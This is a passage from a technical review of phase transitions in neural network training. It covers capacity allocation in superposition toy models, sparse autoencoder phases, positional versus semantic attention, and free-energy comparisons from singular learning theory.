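and a little extra capacity for feature $i$ lowers the loss at the rate $2(\ell_i/C_i)^2$. At the optimum, this rate must be the same for all features that have a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. Let $\mu$ be the common value of $\ell_i/C_i$. For $k>3$, the optimal allocation is

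$$C_i=\frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\mu-2}{k-3}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The multiplier $\mu$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $m$. The network ignores features with $v_i\le 2\mu/(k-1)$ and gives a whole dimension to those with $v_i\ge\mu$.

Two features in one dimension show what this buys. The loss becomes

$$L=(k-1)\left[(\ell_1-v_1)^2+(\ell_2-v_2)^2\right]+4\,\ell_1\ell_2$$

Start from the dedicated solution, $\ell_1=v_1$ and $\ell_2=0$. Raising $\ell_2$ slightly changes the loss at the rate $4v_1-2(k-1)v_2$. This turns negative, and sharing begins to pay, at

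$$\frac{v_2}{v_1}=\frac{2}{k-1}$$

At $k=9$, the boundary is at 0.25. Beyond it, the capacity of the second feature is

$$C_2=\frac{(k-1)v_2-2v_1}{(k-3)(v_1+v_2)}$$

which starts from zero. At $k=9$ it is 0.05 when the ratio $v_2/v_1$ is 0.3, 0.22 when the ratio is 0.5, and 0.5 when the features are equally important. The transition is continuous, unlike the jump in the ReLU autoencoder. (The two importance scales are not the same, incidentally. Ignoring a feature here costs an amount proportional to $v_i^2$, whereas in the autoencoder the cost is proportional to $I$.)

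No rival can be missing from this calculation. The loss is a quadratic function of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and for $k>3$ it curves upwards in every direction, so it has only one minimum. For $k<3$ it curves downwards along the line that trades one length for the other. The minimum is then at an end of the range, where the network represents one feature and ignores the other, and the best solution switches abruptly between the two features at $v_1=v_2$. At $k=3$ the loss is linear along that line, so the minimum is still at an end unless the features are equally important, in which case every split gives the same loss. The same holds with more features. Above $k=3$, each additional bit of capacity given to a feature reduces the loss by less than the last, which favours spreading capacity across features, while below $k=3$ it reduces the loss by more, which favours representing each feature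 fully or not at all.

The method that Scherlis and colleagues use works only if extra capacity never raises the best achievable loss and some weight matrix exists for every allocation. They prove that any set of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to $m$ is achievable. Shi and colleagues stress that the threshold at $k=3$ is specific to this quadratic objective with centred features, and may not hold for sparse features in another model.

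Capacity would not have been enough to describe the ReLU autoencoder, because the definition of capacity squares every overlap and so discards its sign. An antipodal pair and a confused-feature solution both give each feature a capacity of 1/2. They also have equal loss in the quadratic model, so there is no need to distinguish them there. In the bias-free ReLU model, however, one has twice the loss of the other at $p=0.8$, and a map coloured by capacity would still show them as one phase.

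### What changes with the activation function

For six features and three hidden units, Scherlis and colleagues varied the importance of one feature and compared the phase diagram from the formula with one from trained networks. The two diagrams agree well. When features are dense, a line of jumps separates "ignored" from "fully represented". The line ends at the point where $k=3$ and all features are equally important. Beyond that point is a region where features share dimensions. At $k=9$, this region lies between importance ratios of 0.36 and 1.82, according to the general formulas. However sparse the features are, a feature more than 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension.

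They then replaced the squaring in both the network and the target with a ReLU or a GeLU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. The diagram kept its general shape, with a sharp switch at low kurtosis and a smoother change through sharing at high kurtosis.

The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues gave different diagrams. They include a large region where the feature's capacity stays near 1/2, presumably because of antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, but not with six in five, the autoencoder also keeps a feature in superposition when that feature is orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Scherlis and colleagues attribute such differences to the nonlinearity, the model or both. A list of candidate solutions that is complete for one model therefore can't be assumed complete for another.

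### Bounds that cover all weights

A lower bound on the loss can replace a complete list of candidate solutions. If no weights can get below some value, and a known solution reaches it, then no other solution can have a lower loss. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) comes close to this for a variant of the original toy model. The variant has no biases, its features are all equally important and symmetric about zero, and it uses an odd power, $t^r$, instead of the ReLU.

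Performance is measured by how far the loss falls below that of a network that always returns zero. Without superposition, the best possible reduction is proportional to $pm$. With superposition, no weight matrix can achieve more than a constant times $pm^r$. When there are more than $m^r$ features and $p$ is below about $m^{-r}$, an explicit construction matches this bound up to a constant. For $r=3$ and ten hidden dimensions, superposition therefore reduces the loss by roughly a hundred times as much as dedicated dimensions do once features are active less than once in a thousand inputs.

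The unknown constants make the result too coarse to locate a boundary, but it does rule out an unlisted solution that is better than the construction by a large factor as the network grows. At higher densities there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds, and numerical optimisation with 10 and 15 hidden dimensions did not settle which bound is closer to the true value. A solution better than the construction could therefore exist at those densities.

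### Using symmetry to build the list

Most models allow neither a full minimisation nor a tight bound, but symmetry can still make the search manageable. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) uses symmetry to study networks whose loss is unchanged by reordering the rows or the columns of the weight matrix. In the simplest case, one of the best solutions is the identity matrix, which stays the same when its rows and columns are reordered in the same way. Empirically, the worse minima and the saddles keep much of this symmetry.

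That leaves far fewer unknowns. A $d\times d$ matrix with the full symmetry has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so it has two unknowns instead of $d^2$. Singling out one hidden unit and its matching input gives five. One can search for points of zero gradient within such a family, and these also have zero gradient among all matrices, because the gradient at a symmetric point has the same symmetry. But the symmetry of the minima is only an empirical observation, and this search would miss a minimum with little symmetry.

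*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) starts with a family of minima from many training runs and fits a statistical mixture to the overlaps of the trained units. The units fall into two groups, and this grouping gives the form of the solution to be analysed. This kind of search can find forms that nobody thought of, but only if training reaches them.

Chen and colleagues used symmetry to catalogue the solutions of the toy model with six features in two dimensions, in the limit where exactly one feature is active at a time. The loss stays the same when all the directions are rotated together or the features are relabelled along with their biases, so they could list the directions in anticlockwise order and describe each solution by lengths, angles and biases. The critical points they know of (points where the gradient is zero) are built on regular polygons, or $k$-gons,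 where $k$ is now the number of corners, not kurtosis.

Three counts identify a family: the number of corners, the number of ignored features with a positive bias, and the number of corners switched off by a large negative bias. Each positive bias has to equal 1/12, the average value of a feature. Chen and colleagues have seen switched-off corners only in 4-gons. One family has six corners, two have five, and fifteen have four, for a total of 18.

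| Corners | Length of a working corner | Its bias | Families | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.32 | −0.62 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 1.17 | −0.28 | 2 | 0.062 and 0.069 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0.097 to 0.333 |

For the 4-gons, each feature that the network ignores or switches off adds 1/18 to the loss, and a positive bias on an ignored feature reduces that amount by an eighth. At a loss of 0.333, all four corners are off and the network outputs zero.

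Chen and colleagues prove that these candidate solutions are critical points, but do not claim to have found them all. To check for missing ones, they sampled from the posterior, grouped the samples using a distance that ignores rotation and relabelling, and inspected members of each group. With more than 400 training examples, the samples were close to known solutions. With fewer examples, high-loss variants and possibly unknown solutions began to matter. However, an odd-looking sample isn't always a new solution. For example, a 5-gon may have a short sixth vector, but if the bias on that feature is negative enough, the loss is exactly that of an ordinary 5-gon.

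The catalogue also applies only to the limit in which it was derived. If two features are never active together in that limit, the catalogue cannot contain anything like the confused-feature solution, which is advantageous only when two features are often active together. A follow-up project, *toy models of superposition 2*, reproduced the results of Chen and colleagues and then trained networks over a wide range of sparsities.

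### Signs of an incomplete list

If a trained network has a lower expected loss than every candidate, even with each candidate optimally tuned, the list is incomplete. The loss has to be measured on the full input distribution, because luck or memorisation can bring a network's loss on a small training set below its expected loss. A nonzero gradient at a candidate is nearly as strong evidence that a solution is missing, as the bias-free $[1,0]$ shows.

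Solutions that match no description on the list are worth examining even if their loss is unremarkable. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features in 30 dimensions and plotted the capacity of each feature, the values clustered at certain fractions. Some of these fractions correspond to familiar shapes, such as 1/2 for antipodal pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Another, 3/8, corresponds to a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees), which few people would have listed in advance.

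A recent experiment shows how badly a list of candidate solutions can fail. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, studied sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to pull features out of superposition by rebuilding an activation from a few learned directions. The planned 165-cell diagram was meant to show where such a network recovers the true features and where it merges features that occur together. The test data had 256 known features in 64 dimensions, and in some pairs one feature was active only when the other was.

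Plascencia trained 200 networks in ten of the cells. None recovered the full set of features or merged a pair. All ended in a third, "diffuse" state. They rebuilt the input almost perfectly, but the learned directions were mostly far from the true ones, and the share of available directions that were active was 10 to 28 times what the data called for. Doubling the training time in one cell changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 networks, trained across the whole grid with a more common optimiser, also produced no recoveries or merges.

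Plascencia suggests that training may not reach the minima that theory describes. For two nested features, the known minimum merges them. But that result assumes the best possible code for each input, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to compute its code in one step, with a linear map and a ReLU. Under this constraint, the diffuse state could be the true minimum. One could distinguish the two explanations by fixing the directions at the true features, or at merged ones, training only the encoder, and comparing the resulting objective with that of the diffuse networks. If the diffuse networks have a lower objective, the original list of candidates was missing the best solution, and if they have a higher one, training got stuck.

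## Comparing losses in large systems

A researcher can list and score the solutions by hand for two features in one dimension, but 10,000 features in several hundred dimensions have far too many possible arrangements to list. In large systems, however, the details of individual features tend to average out, so a few numbers, such as the fraction of features represented, may be enough to determine the loss. One can then minimise the loss over those numbers instead of over all the weights.

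One way to get such numbers is to guess a simple family of solutions and approximate its loss, as Guo and colleagues do for the toy model of superposition. The other is to study a model in which a few quantities exactly determine the loss in the limit of infinite system size.

### A one-parameter family

Guo and colleagues give all $n$ features equal importance and equal density. On average $E$ of them are active at once, so the density is $E/n$. Active values are uniform between 0 and 2, with mean 1 and mean square $4/3$. The assumed family has one main parameter, $r$. The network represents $r$ features, with directions of equal length and equal biases, and gives the other $n-r$ features a length of zero. The loss per feature is then

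$$L(r) = \frac{r}{n}\,L_{\text{rep}}(r) + \left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)L_{\text{drop}}$$

Dropping a feature costs its mean square, $L_{\text{drop}}\approx\frac{4}{3}\frac{E}{n}$. (The best constant guess lowers this only by $(E/n)^2$, which is negligible for rare features.)

Representing a feature adds loss through interference. Each other active feature contributes its value times its overlap with the output's direction to each output. Guo and colleagues treat the sum of these contributions as Gaussian noise, with variance equal to the number of active represented features, times $4/3$, times the mean squared overlap.

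A theorem known as the Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be. For $r$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}$$

For three vectors in a plane, the bound is $1/4$, which an equilateral triangle achieves. When $r$ is much larger than $m$, the bound is close to $1/m$, the value for randomly chosen directions. Guo and colleagues assume that the trained network reaches the bound, and call the method the partial random projection approximation.

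### The critical width

Suppose first that the network represents every feature and that the noise is weak, with variance $\sigma^2 \approx 4E/3m$. Most features are inactive on any given input, and their outputs should be zero, so the network needs a negative bias to keep the noise from passing through the ReLU. The rarer the active features are, the more outputs must stay at zero. The best bias is about $-\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n/E)}$.

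This bias also makes the outputs of active features too low. Longer directions can compensate for part of the error. They multiply the output, though, while the bias shifts it, so the two can't cancel for every value of the feature. With values uniform between 0 and 2, a quarter of the squared shift remains. Multiplying by the density gives

$$L_{\text{rep}} \approx \frac{E}{n}\cdot\frac{2\sigma^2\log(n/E)}{4} = \frac{2}{3}\,\frac{E^2}{nm}\log\frac{n}{E}$$

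The loss from representing a feature falls as the network gets wider, while the loss from dropping it stays the same. The two losses are equal at a width of $m=\tfrac12E\log(n/E)$, which is about 132 for $n=10{,}000$ and $E=50$.

Equating the costs gives the right scaling, but it compares only two options for all features at once. If the network represents a fraction $f=r/n$ of the features, only $fE$ active features produce noise, so $L_{\text{rep}}$ is smaller by a factor of $f$. The total loss is

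$$L(f) \approx \frac{4E}{3n}\left[1-f+\frac{f^2}{2m}\,E\log\frac{n}{E}\right]$$

The minimum is at $f=m/(E\log(n/E))$ until this reaches 1. The critical width, above which the network represents everything, is therefore

$$m^* \approx E\log\frac{n}{E}$$

or 265 in the example, twice the width at which the costs are equal. The factor of two arises because a newly represented feature has its own error and also adds noise to every other represented feature. Guo and colleagues note that the same scaling appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

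The formula for $L(f)$ also shows why the transition is continuous. As a function of $f$, the loss is a parabola with a single minimum, which moves towards $f=1$ as the network widens and stops there. The minimum loss has the same slope on both sides of $m^*$, so it has no kink. At a width of 132, representing all the features and representing none have equal loss, but representing half of them has a loss 25% lower than either. Comparing only the two extremes would therefore have wrongly suggested a first-order transition.

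The factor in front of $E\log(n/E)$ is much less reliable than the scaling. The derivation assumes that the bias is small compared with the values of active features, which is true only well above the critical width. At $m^*$, the formulas give a bias of about $-1.6$, while the average active value is 1. Guo and colleagues also find that the general version of the formula predicts that $m^*$ grows when active values are more spread out around the same mean, whereas in trained networks it shrinks. They therefore draw the boundary by minimising the approximate loss numerically over the length, the bias and $r$, without assuming weak noise. This reproduces the trend seen in trained networks.

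### The test on trained networks

To test the prediction for $n=10{,}000$ and $E=50$, Guo and colleagues trained networks of many widths for 30,000 steps each. Every step used a new batch of 10,000 inputs, so the networks minimised the expected loss instead of fitting a fixed data set. All directions started with length 1.

In narrow networks, the lengths split into two groups, one of order 1 and the other near zero, which means the network had dropped some features even though all were statistically identical. As the width increased, the second group shrank and eventually disappeared. Guo and colleagues count networks with at least 350 dimensions as representing every feature. The fraction of features represented and the loss both closely followed the numerical prediction. When they also varied $E$, the predicted boundary followed the one found in trained networks, and dividing the width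 by $E\log(n/E)$ aligned the transitions at different $E$. Repeating several settings with ten random seeds made almost no difference.

Well below the critical width, dropped features account for most of the loss, so it is close to $4E/3n$ and hardly depends on width. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference. It falls as $1/m$, so doubling the width halves it, and it grows roughly as $E^2$.

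In wide networks the trained loss is slightly lower than the prediction. To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all directions must have equal length, and measured the overlaps. The variance of the overlaps matched the Welch bound in every setting tested, so the assumption that it does holds well. But the noise was not quite Gaussian. The learned directions made large positive noise, the only kind that passes the ReLU and the bias, rarer than in a Gaussian of the same variance. Using the measured noise distribution in the formula reproduced the trained loss. The gap shrinks as the number of features grows relative to the width.

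### Features that fire at different rates

Real features vary in frequency. Guo and colleagues let the density of the $i$-th feature fall as $i^{-\epsilon}$ while keeping $E$ fixed. Networks then represent features in order of frequency, starting with the most common. This delays full representation, because the last features are rarer than average and omitting them adds little to the loss. The numerical method, adapted to represent features in this order, tracks the resulting shift in the boundary.

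The approximation is less accurate for the loss. The total loss falls as the rates become more unequal, but far above the transition the approximation predicts no change, because it treats all represented features alike. In trained networks, common features take up more of the hidden space and receive less interference. A correction that allows for this predicts the right direction of change but overestimates its size, because it assumes small deviations from the average rate. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the most common feature is already about five times as frequent as the average.

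The family is no longer a good description when the rates are very unequal. At $\epsilon=2$, lengths vary continuously from long to short even in narrow networks, with no gap between represented and dropped features. The transition is well defined only up to about $\epsilon=1$.

### Positional and semantic attention

The other method doesn't require guessing what the weights look like. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a single attention layer. The layer mixes items called tokens, and can weight them by their position (positional attention) or their content (semantic attention).

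Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often each token occurs in a sequence. By freezing some weights at zero, they obtained a positional solution and a semantic one, each with test accuracy above 99.8%. After they unfroze the weights, added a little noise and continued training, each network kept its original mechanism.

The model they solve is simpler. Each sequence has two tokens, which are random vectors of dimension $d$. The target output mixes the tokens using a matrix that is itself a weighted average of two parts:

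- A semantic part, with weight $1-\omega$, is a softmax attention matrix that depends on the tokens' projections onto a hidden vector $Q_\star$.
- A positional part, with weight $\omega$, is fixed. In the main example, each output takes 0.6 of the token at its own position and 0.4 of the other.

The network being trained has one weight vector $Q$ of dimension $d$. Its input is the tokens with a positional code added, which is a fixed vector for the first position and the negative of that vector for the second. It has to approximate both parts of the target with $Q$.

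### How a few numbers replace the weights

The calculation uses the proportional limit, in which the number of training examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ both go to infinity while their ratio $\alpha=n/d$ stays fixed. The network has $d$ weights, so $\alpha$ is the number of training examples per weight. For instance, at $d=1{,}000$, $\alpha=1.5$ means 1,500 examples.

The layer's mixing weights depend on $Q$ only through each token's projection onto it. Because the tokens are Gaussian, so are these projections, and three summary statistics describe them:

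- The positional overlap, between $Q$ and the positional code, sets their mean.
- The squared length of $Q$ sets their variance.
- The semantic overlap, between $Q$ and $Q_\star$, sets their correlation with the projections used by the target.

These numbers therefore determine the expected error on a new input. In the proportional limit, they no longer vary between random training sets.

The training loss is harder to calculate, because $Q$ has adapted to the training examples. One way to picture the calculation is to leave out a single example. Without it, its projections $h_1$ and $h_2$ would be ordinary Gaussian draws with the statistics above. Including it moves them to the values $z_1$ and $z_2$ that minimise

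$$\ell(z_1,z_2)+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(z_i-h_i)^2}{2V}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $V$ measures how easily training can shift a projection. The second term limits how far a single example can pull the weights. Averaging these shifts over all examples, and including a penalty on large weights, gives new values for the summary statistics and for $V$. Those values change the distribution of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so one repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. The training loss per dimension is then $\alpha$ times the average of $\ell$ at the shifted projections, plus the penalty.

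Cui and colleagues find two important solutions of these equations. The positional solution has nonzero positional overlap and zero semantic overlap, and the semantic solution has the reverse. Each corresponds to a minimum of the training loss, and inserting the solution's summary statistics into the formula gives the loss at that minimum.

### The crossing at $\alpha_c$

For a sizeable range of $\omega$, the positional minimum has the lower training loss when examples are scarce, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss once the amount of data exceeds a critical value $\alpha_c$. The transition is first-order because the semantic overlap of the best solution jumps from zero to a positive value at $\alpha_c$. Cui and colleagues plot $\alpha_c$ against $\omega$ rather than listing its values. The curve generally rises with $\omega$, since a weaker semantic part takes more data to detect.

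This boundary comes from comparing the lowest penalised training loss near each solution, so it already reflects the limited number of examples, even though the comparison has no complexity term. A posterior would also depend on complexity, so the preferred solution could switch at a different $\alpha$.

To check the losses, Cui and colleagues ran gradient descent at $d=1{,}000$, starting either at the positional code or at $Q_\star$, and averaged over 24 random instances. At $\omega=0.3$, the difference in training loss, the overlaps and the test error agreed well with the theory, and the agreement improved as they increased $n$ and $d$ together. They also compared the two starting points across a grid of $\alpha$ and $\omega$ and drew the predicted boundary over the map.

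Starting at $Q_\star$ requires knowing the answer, so these runs test the calculated losses, not whether ordinary training finds the better minimum. From random starting points, training can end in either minimum or in neither. Further experiments without a matching theory suggest that the transition still occurs when the model is changed. It moves to larger $\alpha$ when tokens are correlated or when $Q$ is split into separate query and key weights, as is usual in transformers.

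Cui and colleagues also compare the attention layer with a purely positional model, a $2\times2$ matrix that mixes the tokens in the same way for every input. Because this model has only four weights and the number of examples grows with $d$, it learns the best fixed mixture, which is the average of the target's mixing matrix. In the $\omega=0.3$ example, the attention layer has a higher test error than the positional model whenever $\alpha<\alpha_c$. The attention layer's positional solution still depends partly on the tokens' content, in a direction unrelated to the target, which probably adds noise.

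Above $\alpha_c$ the attention layer improves, and it overtakes the positional model at a second threshold, $\alpha_l$. In every setting that Cui and colleagues examined, $\alpha_l$ was at least as large as $\alpha_c$. Between the two thresholds, the best attention solution is already semantic but still performs worse than the positional model, which uses only four fixed numbers. Using the positional model as a benchmark to detect semantic attention would therefore place the change of mechanism too late.

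### Several attention heads

Later work applies similar reductions to other attention models. In the copying task of Lavie and colleagues, symmetry determines which few directions in the attention matrix matter, and the posterior concentrates on the best values along them. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) extends the proportional limit to several attention heads, which are attention mechanisms that run in parallel.

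The attention layer has to pick out the one informative token in a sequence of noise. In the simplest version, the informative token contains two hidden directions. One always has the same sign, while the other's sign flips at random from sequence to sequence. A single attention pattern can use the constant direction, but using the flipping one takes two heads, one for each sign.

With few examples, both heads learn the same pattern. Above a critical $\alpha$, they gradually split, and each adapts to one sign. This transition is continuous, so Catteau and colleagues locate it by calculating where the shared solution becomes unstable, rather than by comparing losses.

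When the penalty on large weights is weak, another phase can appear before specialisation, in which the two heads differ because they have fitted random fluctuations in the training examples. This difference is unrelated to the flipping direction, so a swept map coloured by how much the heads differ would place specialisation too early. In a version where all the hidden directions vary in strength, the heads recover the strongest first, and each weaker one requires more data.

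Catteau and colleagues could start training from random weights, and in the settings they tested, training reached the predicted global minimum. The continuous transition may help, because it leaves no old minimum for training to get stuck in.

They also trained a small version of the language model BERT from scratch on data sets of different sizes. Attention heads that track grammatical relations emerged over a fairly narrow range of sizes, along with abrupt changes in the loss. This resembles the solvable model, but they mapped the behavior by varying only the data set size and did not derive a phase boundary.

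### What is known about the global minimum

Guo and colleagues find the best solution within an assumed family, so they could miss a better one outside it. The exact loss of a specific set of weights would be an upper bound on the true minimum, but their approximate loss is not, because it describes idealised noise instead of an actual weight matrix. For example, $m$ antipodal pairs in $m$ dimensions meet the Welch bound. Unlike Gaussian noise, their interference is zero unless both members of a pair are active, yet the approximation gives them the same loss as any other arrangement of $2m$ features that meets the bound. The evidence that the family is adequate comes from the trained networks, whose lengths form the assumed groups and whose lower loss has a known explanation.

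Cui and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the weights, and they show that solutions of their equations correspond to points where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Their claim about the global minimum still depends on two unproved steps. They looked for other solutions and found none with a lower loss, but did not prove that none exists. They also assume that the iterative algorithm used in the derivation converges. An alternative derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics and makes a simplifying assumption called replica symmetry. Both assumptions are well founded for convex losses, which have no separate local minima, but the loss here is not convex. Catteau and colleagues also assume replica symmetry, and warn that it needs particular scrutiny when the penalty on large weights is weak.

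Rigorous results exist for unlimited data. In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) study a closely related attention layer that is trained on each example only once and whose weight vector has a fixed length. The expected loss is then an exact function of the semantic alignment and one positional alignment per token. For two tokens, these are three numbers confined to a ball of radius 1, so one can search the whole landscape for minima. They find local minima, and training does not always separate positional from semantic structure. Their result can't confirm the value of $\alpha_c$, however, because it covers the expected loss, while $\alpha_c$ depends on the training loss with a limited number of examples.

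## Adding complexity: the free energy of each solution

All the boundaries so far come from comparing losses. With limited data, the size of the region around each solution also matters, and the local free energy combines loss and region size into a single quantity.

### Splitting the posterior into phases

From here on, $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters, counting both weights and biases. Divide parameter space into regions $\mathcal W_\alpha$, one for each phase, and let $w_\alpha$ be the best solution in its region. The posterior weight of a phase, before normalisation, is

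$$Z_\alpha=\int_{\mathcal W_\alpha}\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw$$

and its local free energy is $F_\alpha=-\log Z_\alpha$. The probability of phase $\beta$ divided by that of phase $\alpha$ is $e^{F_\alpha-F_\beta}$, so a free energy lower by 3 makes a phase about 20 times as probable.

The free energy of the whole posterior is $-\log\sum_\alpha e^{-F_\alpha}$. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is close to the smallest $F_\alpha$, since the exponential suppresses the others. We can therefore find the preferred phase by estimating one integral per candidate.

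### An ordinary minimum

Suppose that the loss has a single lowest point in the region and curves upwards in every direction. With one parameter, the loss near the minimum is $L_\alpha+\tfrac12h(w-w_\alpha)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The factor $e^{-nL_n}$ is then a bell curve of width $1/\sqrt{nh}$. If the prior hardly changes over that width, the integral is

$$Z_\alpha\approx\varphi(w_\alpha)\,e^{-nL_\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{nh}}$$

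Quadrupling the number of examples halves the width. With $d$ parameters there are $d$ such factors, and taking minus the logarithm gives

$$F_\alpha\approx nL_\alpha+\frac d2\log n+c_\alpha,\qquad c_\alpha=-\log\varphi(w_\alpha)+\tfrac12\log\det H-\tfrac d2\log2\pi$$

where $\det H$ is the product of the curvatures. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the middle term as the price of not knowing the best parameters in advance. The posterior settles into a ball with a radius of about $n^{-1/2}$, and the prior gave that ball a probability of about $n^{-d/2}$. Without $c_\alpha$, the formula is the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models with different numbers of parameters.

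This version does little to separate two solutions of the same network because both have the same $d$. Their complexity terms cancel, leaving only the losses and the constants.

### Degenerate minima

Neural network minima are usually not ordinary, because many parameter settings compute the same function. In the toy model with six features and two dimensions, the pentagon solution represents only five features, and the bias on the sixth can take any negative value without changing the output. More data never narrows the posterior in that direction, so it shouldn't add $\tfrac12\log n$ to the free energy.

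Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, replaces the count of parameters with a measurement of volume. Let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the settings in a phase whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$ it behaves like

$$v(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

up to a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Around an ordinary minimum, the settings form an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=d/2$. A smaller $\lambda$ means that near-optimal settings are more plentiful.

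Levine's example is the loss $a^2b^2$ on a square where $a$ and $b$ run from $-1$ to $1$. Its minimum is the cross formed by the two axes. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the near-optimal settings cover 5.6% of the square. For the ordinary loss $a^2+b^2$ they cover 0.008%, about 700 times less. The exponent of $\varepsilon$ in the covered area is $\tfrac12$ for the cross and 1 for the ordinary loss. The area for the cross also has a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ because the axes intersect.

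The free energy follows from the volume. Grouping the settings by their excess loss $\varepsilon$ turns the integral over all parameters into an integral over a single number:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,C\lambda\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\varepsilon = C\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, and $C\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)$ does not depend on $n$. Minus the logarithm gives the general form of the local free energy,

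$$F_\alpha\approx nL_\alpha+\lambda_\alpha\log n+c_\alpha$$

This short argument uses the expected loss. It is harder to show that the result still holds under the random variation of a finite data set. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states this as a theorem with two further terms. One is $-(m-1)\log\log n$, where the multiplicity $m$ is set by the number of logarithmic factors in the volume ($m=2$ for the cross). The other is a random term that converges to a fixed distribution as $n$ grows. Chen and colleagues include both in $c_\alpha$ and treat it as constant. That is reasonable over a limited range of $n$, since $\log\log n$ rises only from 1.67 to 1.93 between 200 and 1,000 examples.

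Watanabe also works through a neural network with three parameters, whose excess loss is $(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$. Its $\lambda$ is $3/4$, compared with $3/2$ for an ordinary minimum. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of a fixed set of examples.

### What the formula assumes

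The theorem requires a bounded parameter region, a smooth prior and a loss that is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near each point. Applying the theorem to one phase also requires the best solution to lie inside the region, not on its edge. The loss of a ReLU network is not always analytic. Chen and colleagues find that theirs is analytic at many of the polygons they study, but not at the 4-gons.

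Another condition limits how much the difference in loss between a parameter setting and the best solution varies across examples. The average of the squared difference must be no more than a constant times the average difference. Watanabe notes that this holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution or the minimum is nondegenerate, but can fail otherwise. The pentagon is degenerate and can't reproduce its inputs exactly, so neither case applies, and Chen and colleagues have to assume that the condition holds.

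The formula doesn't apply directly to the pentagon phase as a whole. A pentagon that ignores feature 1 and one that ignores feature 6 have the same expected loss but different losses on individual inputs, so the average difference in loss is zero but the average squared difference is not. One can fix this by applying the formula to each version separately and adding up the versions' weights.

The formula also describes large $n$, and we can't tell from the mathematics alone how large $n$ must be. It describes a posterior, not a network trained by gradient descent, a limitation Levine also emphasises.

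### The critical sample size

Let $\Delta$ denote the value for phase $\beta$ minus the value for phase $\alpha$. Two phases have equal free energy when

$$n\,\Delta L+\Delta\lambda\,\log n+\Delta c=0$$

Solving for $n$ gives the critical sample size $n_{cr}$. Suppose that $\beta$ has the lower loss but is more complex. Its advantage in loss, $n|\Delta L|$, grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty for its extra complexity grows only as $\log n$. However small the difference in loss, $\beta$ therefore has the lower free energy once $n$ is large enough.

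If the constants cancel, the condition becomes

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=-\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

The left side increases with $n$ once $n$ is above 2.7, so there is at most one crossing in the range that matters. A second root close to $n=1$ has no practical meaning. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same condition through the posterior odds, which favour the simpler solution until $\log n/n$ falls below $-\Delta L/\Delta\lambda$.

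The right side is positive only if the solution with the lower loss has the higher $\lambda$. A solution that is both more accurate and simpler is preferred from the start, so no switch occurs.

Constants can create exceptions. If two solutions have the same $\lambda$, the tie is at $n=-\Delta c/\Delta L$, and the more accurate one may take over only there because the prior gives it less weight. Lee and colleagues describe another case, in which the losses are equal and the lower-order terms oppose the complexity term. The tie is then at $n=e^{-\Delta c/\Delta\lambda}$, and complexity falls as $n$ grows past it. If $\beta$ is simpler by one unit of $\lambda$ but has a constant that is higher by 5, it overtakes $\alpha$ at about 148 examples.

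### The pentagon and the hexagon

Chen and colleagues apply the equation to the polygons they catalogued for six features in two dimensions, again with exactly one feature active at a time. The table includes the 5⁺-gon, their name for a pentagon whose ignored feature has a positive bias.

| Solution | Loss $L$ | $\lambda$ | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.628 |
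| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 |

The network has 18 parameters, so an ordinary minimum would have $\lambda=9$. All three values are lower because these solutions have directions in which the loss doesn't change, and the pentagon has the most.

From the pentagon to the hexagon, $\Delta L=-0.02055$ and $\Delta\lambda=1.5$. Without the constants, $n/\log n$ has to equal $1.5/0.02055=73.0$, which gives $n_{cr}\approx445$.

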